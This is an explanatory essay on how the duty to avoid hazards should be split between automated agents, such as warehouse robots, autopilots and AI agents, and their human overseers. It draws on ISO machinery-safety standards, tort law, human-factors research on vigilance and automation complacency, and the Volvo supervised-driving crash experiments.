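# Dividing the duty to avoid hazards between automated agents and their human overseers

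## What is divided when a machine acts and a human oversees it?

Many machines now choose and carry out actions by themselves while a person watches over them. Robots carry goods through warehouses, autopilots fly airliners, and AI agents (programs driven by an AI model) write software and run commands on people's computers. Such a machine or program is an automated agent, and the person who watches it, approves or corrects its actions, or can stop it is its overseer. When a danger arises, one of the two has to notice it and act in time. How to divide that duty is a question for safety engineers and for researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Courts and regulators face it after an accident.

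One possible answer is perception-based allocation, in which the duty to avoid a hazard falls on whichever party can perceive it. This sounds close to common sense but is harder to judge, because "hazard", "avoid" and "duty" each cover several things, which can be split between the parties.

### From hazard to harm

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), the international standard on the safe design of machinery. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and harm as physical injury or damage to health. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard, and a hazardous event is whatever triggers the harm. For example, a heavy crate on a weak shelf is a hazard even in an empty building. A worker who walks underneath is in a hazardous situation. The collapse of the shelf is a hazardous event, and the worker's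 broken shoulder is the harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

Someone can break the chain by moving the crate, propping up the shelf or keeping the worker out of the aisle. ISO tells designers to assume that a hazard on a machine will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody does anything about it. Designers therefore can't discount a hazard because it has gone unnoticed for years without causing harm.

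ISO's definition of harm excludes damage to property, so it would not cover a command that deletes a company's records. For software agents, a wider definition that includes such damage is more useful. A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), notes that the same risk assessment process can work equally well for property and the environment. ISO closed the vote on the draft in December 2025, and its catalogue lists April 2027 as the publication date.

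The chain also carries over to robots that take orders in ordinary language. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, write the hazardous situation as a relation between a hazard η, a person p and a state of the world s:

hs(η, p, s) holds exactly when Exposed(p, η, s) holds.

In words, the state s puts the person within reach of the hazard. The notation adds little to ISO's definition, but it shows that recognizing a hazardous situation takes information about both the hazard and the person, and different parties may have each.

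### The four steps of avoidance

ISO's draft revision makes the probability of harm depend on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the "technical and human possibilities to avoid or limit the harm". Those possibilities include how quickly the situation can lead to harm, the person's skill, experience and reflexes, and their awareness of the risk. That awareness may come from general information, direct observation, or warning signs and indicators. Robot engineers assess avoidance more roughly. The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2018) describes a technical report on robot risk assessment, TR R15.306-2016, which rates avoidance as likely, not likely or not possible, based on a person's ability to "sense and elude" a hazardous situation.

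"Sense and elude" involves at least four steps: perceiving the hazard, understanding what it means, deciding what to do about it and acting. These steps match the four stages of information processing that *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses to describe automated systems: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

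Ordinary safety devices split the steps in different ways. A light curtain, which stops a press when a hand breaks a beam, performs every step by a fixed rule. With an emergency stop button, a person perceives the hazard, understands it and decides to stop, and the machine only carries out the stop. A warning lamp on an overheating motor handles only the perceiving and leaves the other steps to a person.

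Newer systems pass the work back and forth between machine and human. In the robot system that Obi and colleagues built, a language model first lists the hazards a command might involve. Fixed rules then authorize the command, reject it, or refer it to the human because critical information is missing. If the command is to bring hot coffee to somebody's daughter, the missing information might be her age. The human supplies it, and the machine resumes its analysis.

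Avoidance fails if any of the four steps fails. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, given that the earlier steps succeeded, all four succeed only about 81 percent of the time (0.95 to the fourth power). Whenever the work changes hands between steps, one party also has to send a message and the other has to understand it, which takes time and adds another place to fail. The party that is best at perceiving a hazard may therefore not be the best at avoiding it.

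An older way of describing automation uses a single scale of ten levels. The scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the bottom the human does everything, around the middle the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at the top the computer decides and acts alone.

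The scale is still useful shorthand, but a single number can obscure who perceives what. Two operators might each approve a robot's route before it moves, one standing at the end of the aisle and the other in an office, seeing only the map produced by the robot's own sensors. Both arrangements have the same level on the scale, yet only the operator in the aisle could catch an obstacle that the sensors missed. Using the four stages makes this difference clear, because the designer must state separately where the information comes from.

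Parasuraman and colleagues caution that, however the steps are divided, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A designer who assigns perception to the machine cannot assume that the human will do the other three steps as before.

### Four senses of responsibility

"Duty", like "avoid", is a complex term. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) lists four kinds of responsibility that philosophers and lawyers distinguish.

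- Role responsibility is a duty that a party has in advance. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers in her pool, even on a day when nobody gets into trouble.
- Causal responsibility is how much a party's actions in fact influenced the outcome. A forklift driver who backs into a shelf and brings it down has caused the collapse, whether or not the shelves were any part of his job.
- Legal responsibility, or liability, is what the law makes a party answer for. An employer may have to compensate an injured worker although no manager was in the building.
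- Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. A bystander who could have shouted a warning at no cost, and kept quiet out of spite, deserves blame even where no law required the shout.

Who should avoid a hazard is a question of role responsibility, and answering it requires a rule that the parties can know before anything goes wrong. The other three senses of responsibility still matter when choosing that rule, because a role that its holder cannot carry out protects nobody and may expose that person to blame.

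Douer and Meyer give three reasons why a person's role responsibility can differ from their causal responsibility when they work with automation. First, the person may have a duty but lack the authority to fulfil it. For example, a warehouse operator might have to keep the aisles safe without having permission to halt the robots. Second, the operator may have formal authority, but the system is too opaque for them to use it sensibly. Third, the operator may have both authority and understanding, but the outcome depends so much on chance that their actions do little to change what is likely to happen. The law may still treat the human as fully responsible in all three cases. Douer and Meyer also propose a numerical measure of the human's share of causal responsibility.

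A machine can have a role in the limited sense that its designers have given it a function, such as stopping for obstacles, and people can check whether it performs that function. It can also be among the causes of an accident. But it cannot pay damages, and few people would think it worth blaming. Behind any duty that a machine carries are the people who designed it, sold it or put it to work. ISO puts the designer first because protective measures built in at the design stage usually work better than those left to the user. In the draft revision, ISO is more explicit about the limits of relying on people. Where it is practicable to remove a hazard or guard against it, a designer may not rely on anyone's training or experience instead.

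### Who has the controls

The last of the four steps, acting, depends on who has hold of the controls, and there are three common arrangements.

Under supervisory control, the machine runs the task while a human sets the goals, monitors progress and intervenes when necessary. The machine may work continuously while the human checks on it from time to time, or it may carry out one instruction, report back and wait for the next. The supervisor could be an operator who looks after twenty warehouse robots from a control room, or a programmer who gives an AI agent a job and reads its report afterwards.

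Under shared control, the human and the machine act on the same controls at the same time, and the system combines their inputs. For example, a motor in a car nudges the steering wheel back toward the middle of the lane while the driver's hands stay on the wheel. Under traded control, one party has full control and later gives it up to the other. A pilot trades control when she switches on the autopilot after take-off and switches it off before landing. A takeover is the moment when the human assumes control from the machine, which may happen at the machine's request or on the human's own initiative.

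De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate the choice between the last two arrangements, given the known pitfalls of automation. Real products often mix them, and several numbered levels of driving automation describe such mixtures.

The arrangement matters for hazards mainly because it affects how quickly the human can act. If a box falls off a truck two seconds ahead, a driver under shared control already has her hands on the wheel. A driver who has traded control away must first look up, work out what is happening and take over, so she may not be able to steer around the box in time.

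### Who can perceive what

With these distinctions, we can sort hazards by who can perceive them. Here, a party perceives a hazard if it has information that reveals the hazard while there is still time to act. That information may come from eyes or sensors, or from a memo or a calendar entry.

The table uses an invented example in which a robot moves stock through a warehouse. An operator supervises it from a control room that has camera views of the aisles and a button to stop the robot.

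| | The operator can perceive it | The operator cannot perceive it |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot can perceive it** | A fallen pallet blocks an aisle. It shows up on the operator's cameras and on the robot's laser scanner. | A shelf bracket has bent by a few millimetres. The robot's scanner measures the change, which is too small to show on camera. |
| **The robot cannot perceive it** | Visitors will walk through the warehouse at three o'clock. The operator has read the email, and the robot has no access to it. | The concrete floor has a hollow underneath and may give way under a loaded robot. Nothing shows at the surface, and nobody has surveyed it. |

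Unlike the other three entries, the visitors are not themselves a source of harm. The hazard is the moving robot, and only the operator knows that people will soon come within its reach. The robot may well detect them once they step into the aisle, but by then little time is left. The visitors are also poorly equipped to protect themselves. In the draft revision, ISO counts visitors among the people likely to have very little awareness of the machine's hazards or the site's safety procedures.

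The four cases are less clear-cut than they look in the table, partly because information can be split. Suppose the visitors' route passes under the bent bracket. The robot has data about the shelf and the operator knows about the visit, so neither has all the information about the hazard. A rule that assigns the duty to "the party that can perceive the hazard" gives no clear answer here, unless it also requires one of them to share its information.

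A hazard can also move from one case to another. If the robot sends an alert about the bracket, the operator can perceive that hazard too. If someone connects the visitor calendar to the robot's software, information about the visit is available to both, and a survey could reveal the hollow floor. So when engineers choose sensors, alerts and data feeds, they partly decide who can perceive which hazards. Perception is also a matter of degree. A scanner might detect bent brackets nine times out of ten, and it may also raise false alarms about sound ones.

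The case where neither the machine nor its overseer perceives the hazard is the easiest to forget, because nobody on the spot is thinking about it. Rules written in advance do not eliminate this case. Obi and colleagues point out that one common way of checking robot plans catches only what the engineer thought to check for.

Who should act depends on the hazard. Either party could deal with the fallen pallet, and each might leave it to the other. The robot could avoid the bent bracket, stop, or warn an operator who has no independent way to check the warning. The operator could halt the robot before the visitors arrive, if someone is still paying attention at three o'clock. Neither can be expected to avoid the hollow floor, so that duty has to go to someone else or to nobody.

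## Why should the duty fall on whoever can perceive the hazard?

Much of the later debate about how to divide work between people and machines goes back to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a research plan that ten psychologists under Paul Fitts wrote for American aviation planners. Its comparison of human abilities with those of the machines of the time is now known as Fitts's list.

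| Humans did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| detecting very small amounts of light or sound | responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | reasoning deductively, including computation |
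| reasoning inductively | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgment | |

If a designer gave each task to whichever side did it better according to the list, the human would do much of the detecting, since the eye can see the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. Fitts and his colleagues qualified the list by noting that instruments can respond to kinds of energy that eyes and ears miss, and that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Some entries are now out of date, because software recognizes many patterns in images and sound.

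A general ranking is also little help with a particular hazard, because the duty should depend on which party has information about that hazard. In the warehouse example, even an operator with sharp eyes can't see a shelf bracket that has bent too little to show on camera, and the robot can't use its scanner, however good, to detect visitors who haven't arrived yet.

Fitts came closer to perception-based allocation in a less famous passage about dividing duties between people. He argued that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, and decisions should be made near where the information arises. Pilots make the flying decisions because they know about icing and remaining fuel, while ground controllers plan the flow because they know the weather and traffic over a wide area. Perception-based allocation extends this idea from two humans to a human and a machine.

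Fitts also wanted to spread the workload fairly, which can conflict with giving the duty to whoever can perceive the hazard. A pilot landing on instruments is very busy, so a radar operator on the ground can track the plane's position and tell the pilot what heading to fly, even though the pilot could work it out from the cockpit.

### Three grounds for the rule

The moral reason is that nobody can have a duty to avoid a hazard they could not have known about. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI systems, points out that moral responsibility typically requires both a causal link to the outcome and enough knowledge of the situation. If a company blames its operator for a bent bracket that she could not have seen on any camera, it punishes her for bad luck and does not help her notice the next one.

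However, this argument shows only that the operator has no duty about the bracket, not that the robot has one. To conclude that the duty falls on whoever can perceive the hazard, we have to add that somebody on the spot should deal with it. If only one party can perceive the hazard, the duty then falls on that party by elimination. If both can, as with a fallen pallet, the argument doesn't settle which one has the duty.

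The economic argument comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, pay for it. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

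Finding a hazard is part of the cost of avoiding it, and a party that already perceives the hazard doesn't have to pay that part. Suppose the bent bracket has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $50,000 of damage, an expected loss of $500. The robot has found the bend at no extra cost, but by itself it can only avoid the aisle, which slows the work and costs $200. The operator would have to pay $300 to have the shelves measured and $20 for a new bracket. If one party has to do everything, it should be the robot, because $200 is less than $320. But if the robot reports the bend and the operator orders the new bracket, the total cost is little more than $20.

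Under the economic argument, the party that perceives the hazard should often pass on what it knows and leave someone else to act. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, looked for the party best placed both to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. This may be someone who never sees the hazard. If pallets keep falling because of cheap wrapping, the person who buys the wrapping can probably prevent accidents more cheaply than anyone watching the aisles.

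A third reason comes from the doctrine of "last clear chance" in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Whitney's case brief, *Davies v. Mann*, describes the classic example, an English case from 1842. A donkey's owner had tied its forefeet together and left it to graze on a public highway about eight yards wide. A wagon with three horses came down a slight slope at "a smartish pace", with its driver some distance behind the horses, and ran over the donkey.

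The jury awarded the owner 40 shillings. The defendant's lawyer asked for a new trial, arguing that neither side could recover anything where both were at fault. The judges disagreed because the driver could have avoided the donkey with proper care, even if it should not have been there. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a man could justify driving over someone who lay asleep in the road. Casebriefs' *Davies v. Mann* summarizes the general rule that law students now learn from the case. A defendant is liable if he had an opportunity to avoid the accident after the plaintiff no longer had one, and improperly failed to use it.

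The last clear chance doctrine mattered most when a careless plaintiff would otherwise have received nothing. English courts have been able to divide damages according to fault since 1945, as most American states now do, so they have less need for it. The underlying idea still helps decide who should act, but it must be applied carefully to automation. The last party with any chance to prevent an accident is often a human who has just heard an alarm, and if the alarm comes a second before the crash, she hardly has enough time for that chance to count as clear.

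### What a party needs besides perception

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define what an overseer needs in order to reduce risk. She must have causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They treat the first three as the conditions of moral responsibility, which gives a short formula:

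effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions.

Perceiving the hazard is only part of epistemic access. An operator may also see a robot rolling toward a person but lack the causal power to stop it, because the stop button is broken or the control software ignores her command. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options". *Don't blame me* suggests that people notice a similar lack of control. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the decision, and less connected to a drone crash, than those with one. These feelings don't show whether participants could have prevented the crash.

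An overseer's knowledge and power both depend on how much time she has. With only a few seconds to respond to a warning, she may not work out what it means, and if the system accepts an override only for an instant, she may not reach the button. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite research in which drivers needed from 2 to 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. At 30 metres per second, roughly motorway speed, the car travels 60 metres in 2 seconds and 780 metres in 26. It is no use giving a driver who needs 26 seconds a duty to avoid something 100 metres ahead.

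An overseer also needs to understand the system. According to Sterz and colleagues, she needs to know what state it is in, how she can intervene and what would probably happen if she did, though her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. A machine can lack understanding too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe an image classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. It had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

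To rule out this kind of lucky success, they borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the truth. For a hazard detector, the test has two parts:

- If the hazard were there, the detector would report it.
- If the hazard were not there, the detector would not report it.

Both have to hold across a wide range of circumstances, not just in a demonstration. No real detector meets this standard perfectly, so someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for the job. It is still a better definition of "can perceive" than a record of correct answers. A scanner that finds fallen pallets only under bright lights can't perceive them at night, so it shouldn't carry the duty on the night shift.

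The overseer also has to stay attentive and want to do the task properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles that is so dull a normal person's mind wanders. They also suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let doubtful outputs stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but that more motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

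Finally, a party has to know that the duty is its own. This is where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control is most helpful. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a person could be present and press a button without really controlling anything. The two philosophers propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. For a warehouse robot, one such reason is that people shouldn't get hurt.
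- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person also understands that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

The tracing condition can fail even when everyone is competent and means well. In one of their examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it properly. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same thing could happen in a warehouse if the installer knows that the scanner misses glass but assumes that the operator is watching for it, while the operator knows that safety is her job but assumes that the scanner detects everything. Nobody then deals with the glass, even though the two of them together have all the knowledge they need.

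A party that can perceive the hazard should therefore have the duty only if it also understands the hazard, has the time and power to act, and knows that the duty is its own. When no single party meets all these conditions, the designer has to change the arrangement, for example by adding an alert or slowing the robot down, or split the duty so that one party reports the hazard and the other acts.

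### Objections to the rule

Some critics object to comparing humans with machines at all. Jordan (1963), in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems*, argued that a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable, so anyone who designs by comparison will end up designing people out of the system. He saw humans and machines as complementary, not as rivals for the same task.

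Dekker and Woods (2002) went further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title plays on the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". They denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. Like Parasuraman and colleagues, they held that automation changes what people do, but added that it also gives people new strengths and weaknesses, which designers often fail to predict. They advised developers to work on making automated systems good team players instead of asking who does what.

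Some of this criticism doesn't apply to perception-based allocation, which doesn't rank humans and machines in general. Even a well-coordinated team also needs to know who should move a pallet that blocks the aisle. But Dekker and Woods are right that abilities change with how the work is divided. An operator who spots every fallen pallet when she patrols the aisles herself may miss some once a reliable robot does the patrolling. So a designer should judge what the operator can perceive while the automation is running.

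A more serious objection is that designers and buyers decide what each party can perceive. Suppose the warehouse company saves money by leaving a camera out of one aisle. The operator can't perceive hazards there, so under the rule she has no duty to avoid them. Without a further provision, the company can get rid of a duty by buying worse equipment.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Calvert and colleagues list faulty sensors, poor design and poor testing among the causes. The pilots did not understand a new automatic control system, and before the first crash they did not know that it was on board, so they could hardly have had a duty to watch for its errors. Someone still had that duty, though, because other people had decided what the pilots would know.

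The rule should also apply at the design stage. A designer who can foresee that the operator will need certain information has a duty to provide it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must also make it reasonably easy for users to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do.

The EU's AI Act contains similar duties. In the 2024 text that Sterz and colleagues analyse, providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The organization that deploys the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties have been postponed and will not apply before December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Sterz and colleagues also find that the list of what overseers must be able to do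 covers the system's output but not its input. This gap matters because an overseer who doesn't know what the sensors cover can't tell which hazards they will miss.

People on the spot can exploit the rule too. If the duty depends on what an operator actually perceives, she can avoid it by looking away. This is one reason to make it depend on what she could have perceived with reasonable effort. The court in *Davies v. Mann* used a similar standard when it asked whether the driver could have avoided the donkey with ordinary care, so it did not need to know whether he had seen it. Whitney also quotes counsel's account of an earlier case, in which a man who rode violently into an obstruction lost because he "might have seen and avoided" it.

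Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach a similar conclusion by tracing responsibility back to earlier choices. We blame a drunk driver for an accident, even if he could no longer control the car, because he chose to drink. They apply the same reasoning to a pilot whose collision avoidance system leaves him unable to do what he ought to do in an emergency. He may be responsible for the result if he could have checked the system before the flight and didn't.

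The duty to look can't be unlimited, however. A pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and an operator could always have walked the aisles one more time. Calabresi's reasoning suggests that people should keep looking until looking further would be a greater burden than the harm it is likely to prevent. An employer can set that limit in advance, for example by having the operator check every aisle camera once every fifteen minutes. She then knows what her duty is, and other people can check whether she has done it.

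### Hazards that neither party can perceive

Neither the robot nor the operator in the warehouse example can perceive that the floor is hollow. But the reasons for giving the duty to whoever can perceive the hazard also apply to people who made decisions earlier. The company could have surveyed the floor before it bought the robots, and a survey would probably cost less than a collapse. It also had the last clear chance to prevent the accident, since nobody could do much once a loaded robot was on the weak spot. So the duty moves back to those who design the system, limit its use or deploy it.

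Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, in *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, describe a practical tool for this, the "operational envelope" of an autonomous ship. The envelope defines the situations the ship must be able to handle and assigns responsibilities in them to the human operators or the automation. It builds on the "operational design domain" of automated cars, the conditions that a car's designers built it to drive in.

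One example is AutoFerry, a Norwegian project for an autonomous passenger ferry. A hazard analysis of the project listed traffic in the channel as a main hazard, and kayaks in particular because they are difficult to detect. An operator on shore who relied on the ferry's sensors might miss a kayak for the same reason the ferry did. The organization running the service could still prevent a collision by keeping kayaks out of the channel or letting the ferry sail only when the water is empty. According to Hoem and colleagues, at the start of 2021 the project had not settled who would operate the ferry or how they would intervene in an emergency.

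Several organizations may have to share the earlier duty. In the case of the hollow floor, the manufacturer knows the robot's weight and can state what load the floor must bear. The warehouse company controls the building and can survey it. If it surveys only half of the floor, it can program the robots to stay on that half. The operator's duty is then to stop any robot that leaves the surveyed half, which she can do.

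To divide the duty, somebody has to think of the type of hazard, but they don't need to know where it is. They can ask whether the floors are strong enough without suspecting a hollow under aisle seven. Some hazards will be of a type that no designer or company could reasonably have thought of, and nobody has a duty to avoid those hazards in particular. Designers and companies can still plan for surprises in general, for example by making robots lighter and slower, and by keeping people out of the aisles where the robots run so that anyone is less likely to be nearby if a floor gives way.

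## Can a human supervisor still notice hazards while the machine does the work?

A warehouse operator may start to miss fallen pallets once reliable robots patrol the aisles for her. The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants where a computer controls the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. Some designers thought operators were unreliable, so they automated as much as they could and left operators the rest, which was usually checking that the automatic system was working and taking over when it wasn't. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to monitoring, and that automation takes away the practice they need to take over.

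Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and has to step in just when a fault makes the process harder to control. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

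Monitoring is harder than it looks. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the computer's work. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, the operator can't verify those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the readings seem normal until the fault is out of control. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

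Bainbridge supported this argument with examples and other people's research, not an experiment of her own. About thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed cases from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Experimenters have also studied several of the causes separately.

### Watching for rare events

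During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators missed signals. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session (*The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, 1948).

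Mackworth found that people missed more signals as time went on but didn't stop seeing them altogether. Bainbridge cited him when she made the stronger claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

A similar decline occurs in driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which participants pressed a button whenever they detected a hazard during a 40-minute drive. People who supervised an automated car did about as well overall as people who drove by hand, but the supervisors' performance declined more as the drive went on. They raised more false alarms and had more trouble telling hazardous events from harmless ones.

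People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

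The better a machine is, the rarer its failures are, which makes them harder for its overseer to notice. Someone who approves a software agent's commands all day may see very few dangerous ones. A break can help an operator whose attention is flagging, but the hazards will still be rare and so still easy to miss.

### Relying on a machine that usually works

Automation complacency, meaning reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right, is a separate problem. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested it with 24 adults and a simple computer flight simulation. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while an automatic routine watched four gauges and corrected faults. They knew that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to correct any fault it missed. They had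 10 seconds to do so.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For one group, the routine caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other group, the number alternated between 14 and 9. After the fourth block, the second group detected more than 80 percent of the faults that the routine missed, while the first group's detection rate stayed low.

Surprisingly, the level of constant reliability made no significant difference. Participants whose routine missed 7 faults in every block did no better than those whose routine missed 2. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes to imitate a total failure, the constant-reliability group improved but didn't catch up with the other group.

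Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. They found that after about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting the automated routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. This difference disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task, and participants then detected failures very efficiently.

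Complacency therefore has a lot to do with how busy people divide their attention. In the 1992 experiment, the instructions told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated. They had good reason to look at the gauges less often, although they cut back more than they should have. A warehouse operator who also answers the phone and schedules deliveries has the same reason to neglect her cameras.

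A related problem is automation bias, in which people give too much weight to an automated aid's output. They may overlook a hazard because the aid did not report it (an error of omission) or follow the aid's bad advice (an error of commission). In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention plays a central role in each. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

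Automation usually brings benefits along with these losses. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation went with better performance as long as everything worked, but also with poorer awareness of the situation and worse performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely to appear when automation moved from helping people analyze information to choosing actions for them. Among the four steps of avoiding a hazard, the decision is therefore riskier to automate than perception.

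### Seeing a hazard without acting on it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments for the carmaker Volvo in which some drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still hit it. The participants were 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. On a Swedish test track, the car steered and controlled its own speed while following another car at up to 70 km/h. The drivers had to supervise it and could steer or brake at any time.

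After the automation had driven almost flawlessly for 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal either a balloon made to look like a stationary car or a full garbage bag. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a second paper about these experiments, reports that the obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, as the test car passed over a crest. The car in front then hid it again, and when that car swerved, the driver had about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, to respond.

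In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions, and the test car braked for the obstacle by itself. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over 8 seconds at least once. One gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the automatic braking began.

In the other two experiments, which had 76 drivers, the test car neither braked nor gave a warning. The drivers received more thorough instructions, and reminders when they looked away from the road for too long. Some also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

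| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

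Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) crashed. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, all but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the nine drivers who crashed where the rules required hands on the wheel, seven were holding it.

Ten of the 21 drivers said later that they had not noticed the obstacle until the car in front swerved, although they had been looking at the road when the obstacle first came into view. Most drivers who crashed also expected the car to handle the obstacle. One told Victor and colleagues, "I did not do it because I trusted the car", and others realized too late that the car would not act.

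The timing supports this explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues divided the drivers by how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, typically 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the median high-trust driver started steering 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the median low-trust driver. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in those 0.8 seconds. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. About a third of the 21 never touched the wheel, and none of them braked.

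These drivers had information that revealed the hazard, and most had time to act on it, but they didn't understand that they had to. They had been told in training that the car did not detect objects on the road, but half an hour of smooth driving seems to have outweighed that warning. Victor and colleagues compare the driver and car to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. A rule assigning the duty to whoever can perceive the hazard won't prevent this if the driver thinks the car has perceived it too.

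The experiments have two weaknesses. Drivers rated their trust after the obstacle, so the crash may have affected their answers. And no group drove the same route by hand, so we don't know how many of the 21 crashes were due to automation. A driver without automation might also hit a garbage bag that appears 3 seconds ahead.

Lee and colleagues did make that comparison, though with different hazards. They put 48 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each completed four drives on urban roads, by day and by night, either driving by hand or supervising a system that steered and kept to 30 miles per hour. The drivers knew that the system would not respond to hazards. Each drive included six events, such as a pedestrian who walked toward the road and then either crossed or stopped at the edge.

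Eye-tracking glasses recorded when drivers first looked at each hazard. Automation had no significant effect on this timing for five of the six hazards. The sixth was a pedestrian on the left who stopped before reaching the road, and drivers looked at the pedestrian about half a second earlier when the automation was on.

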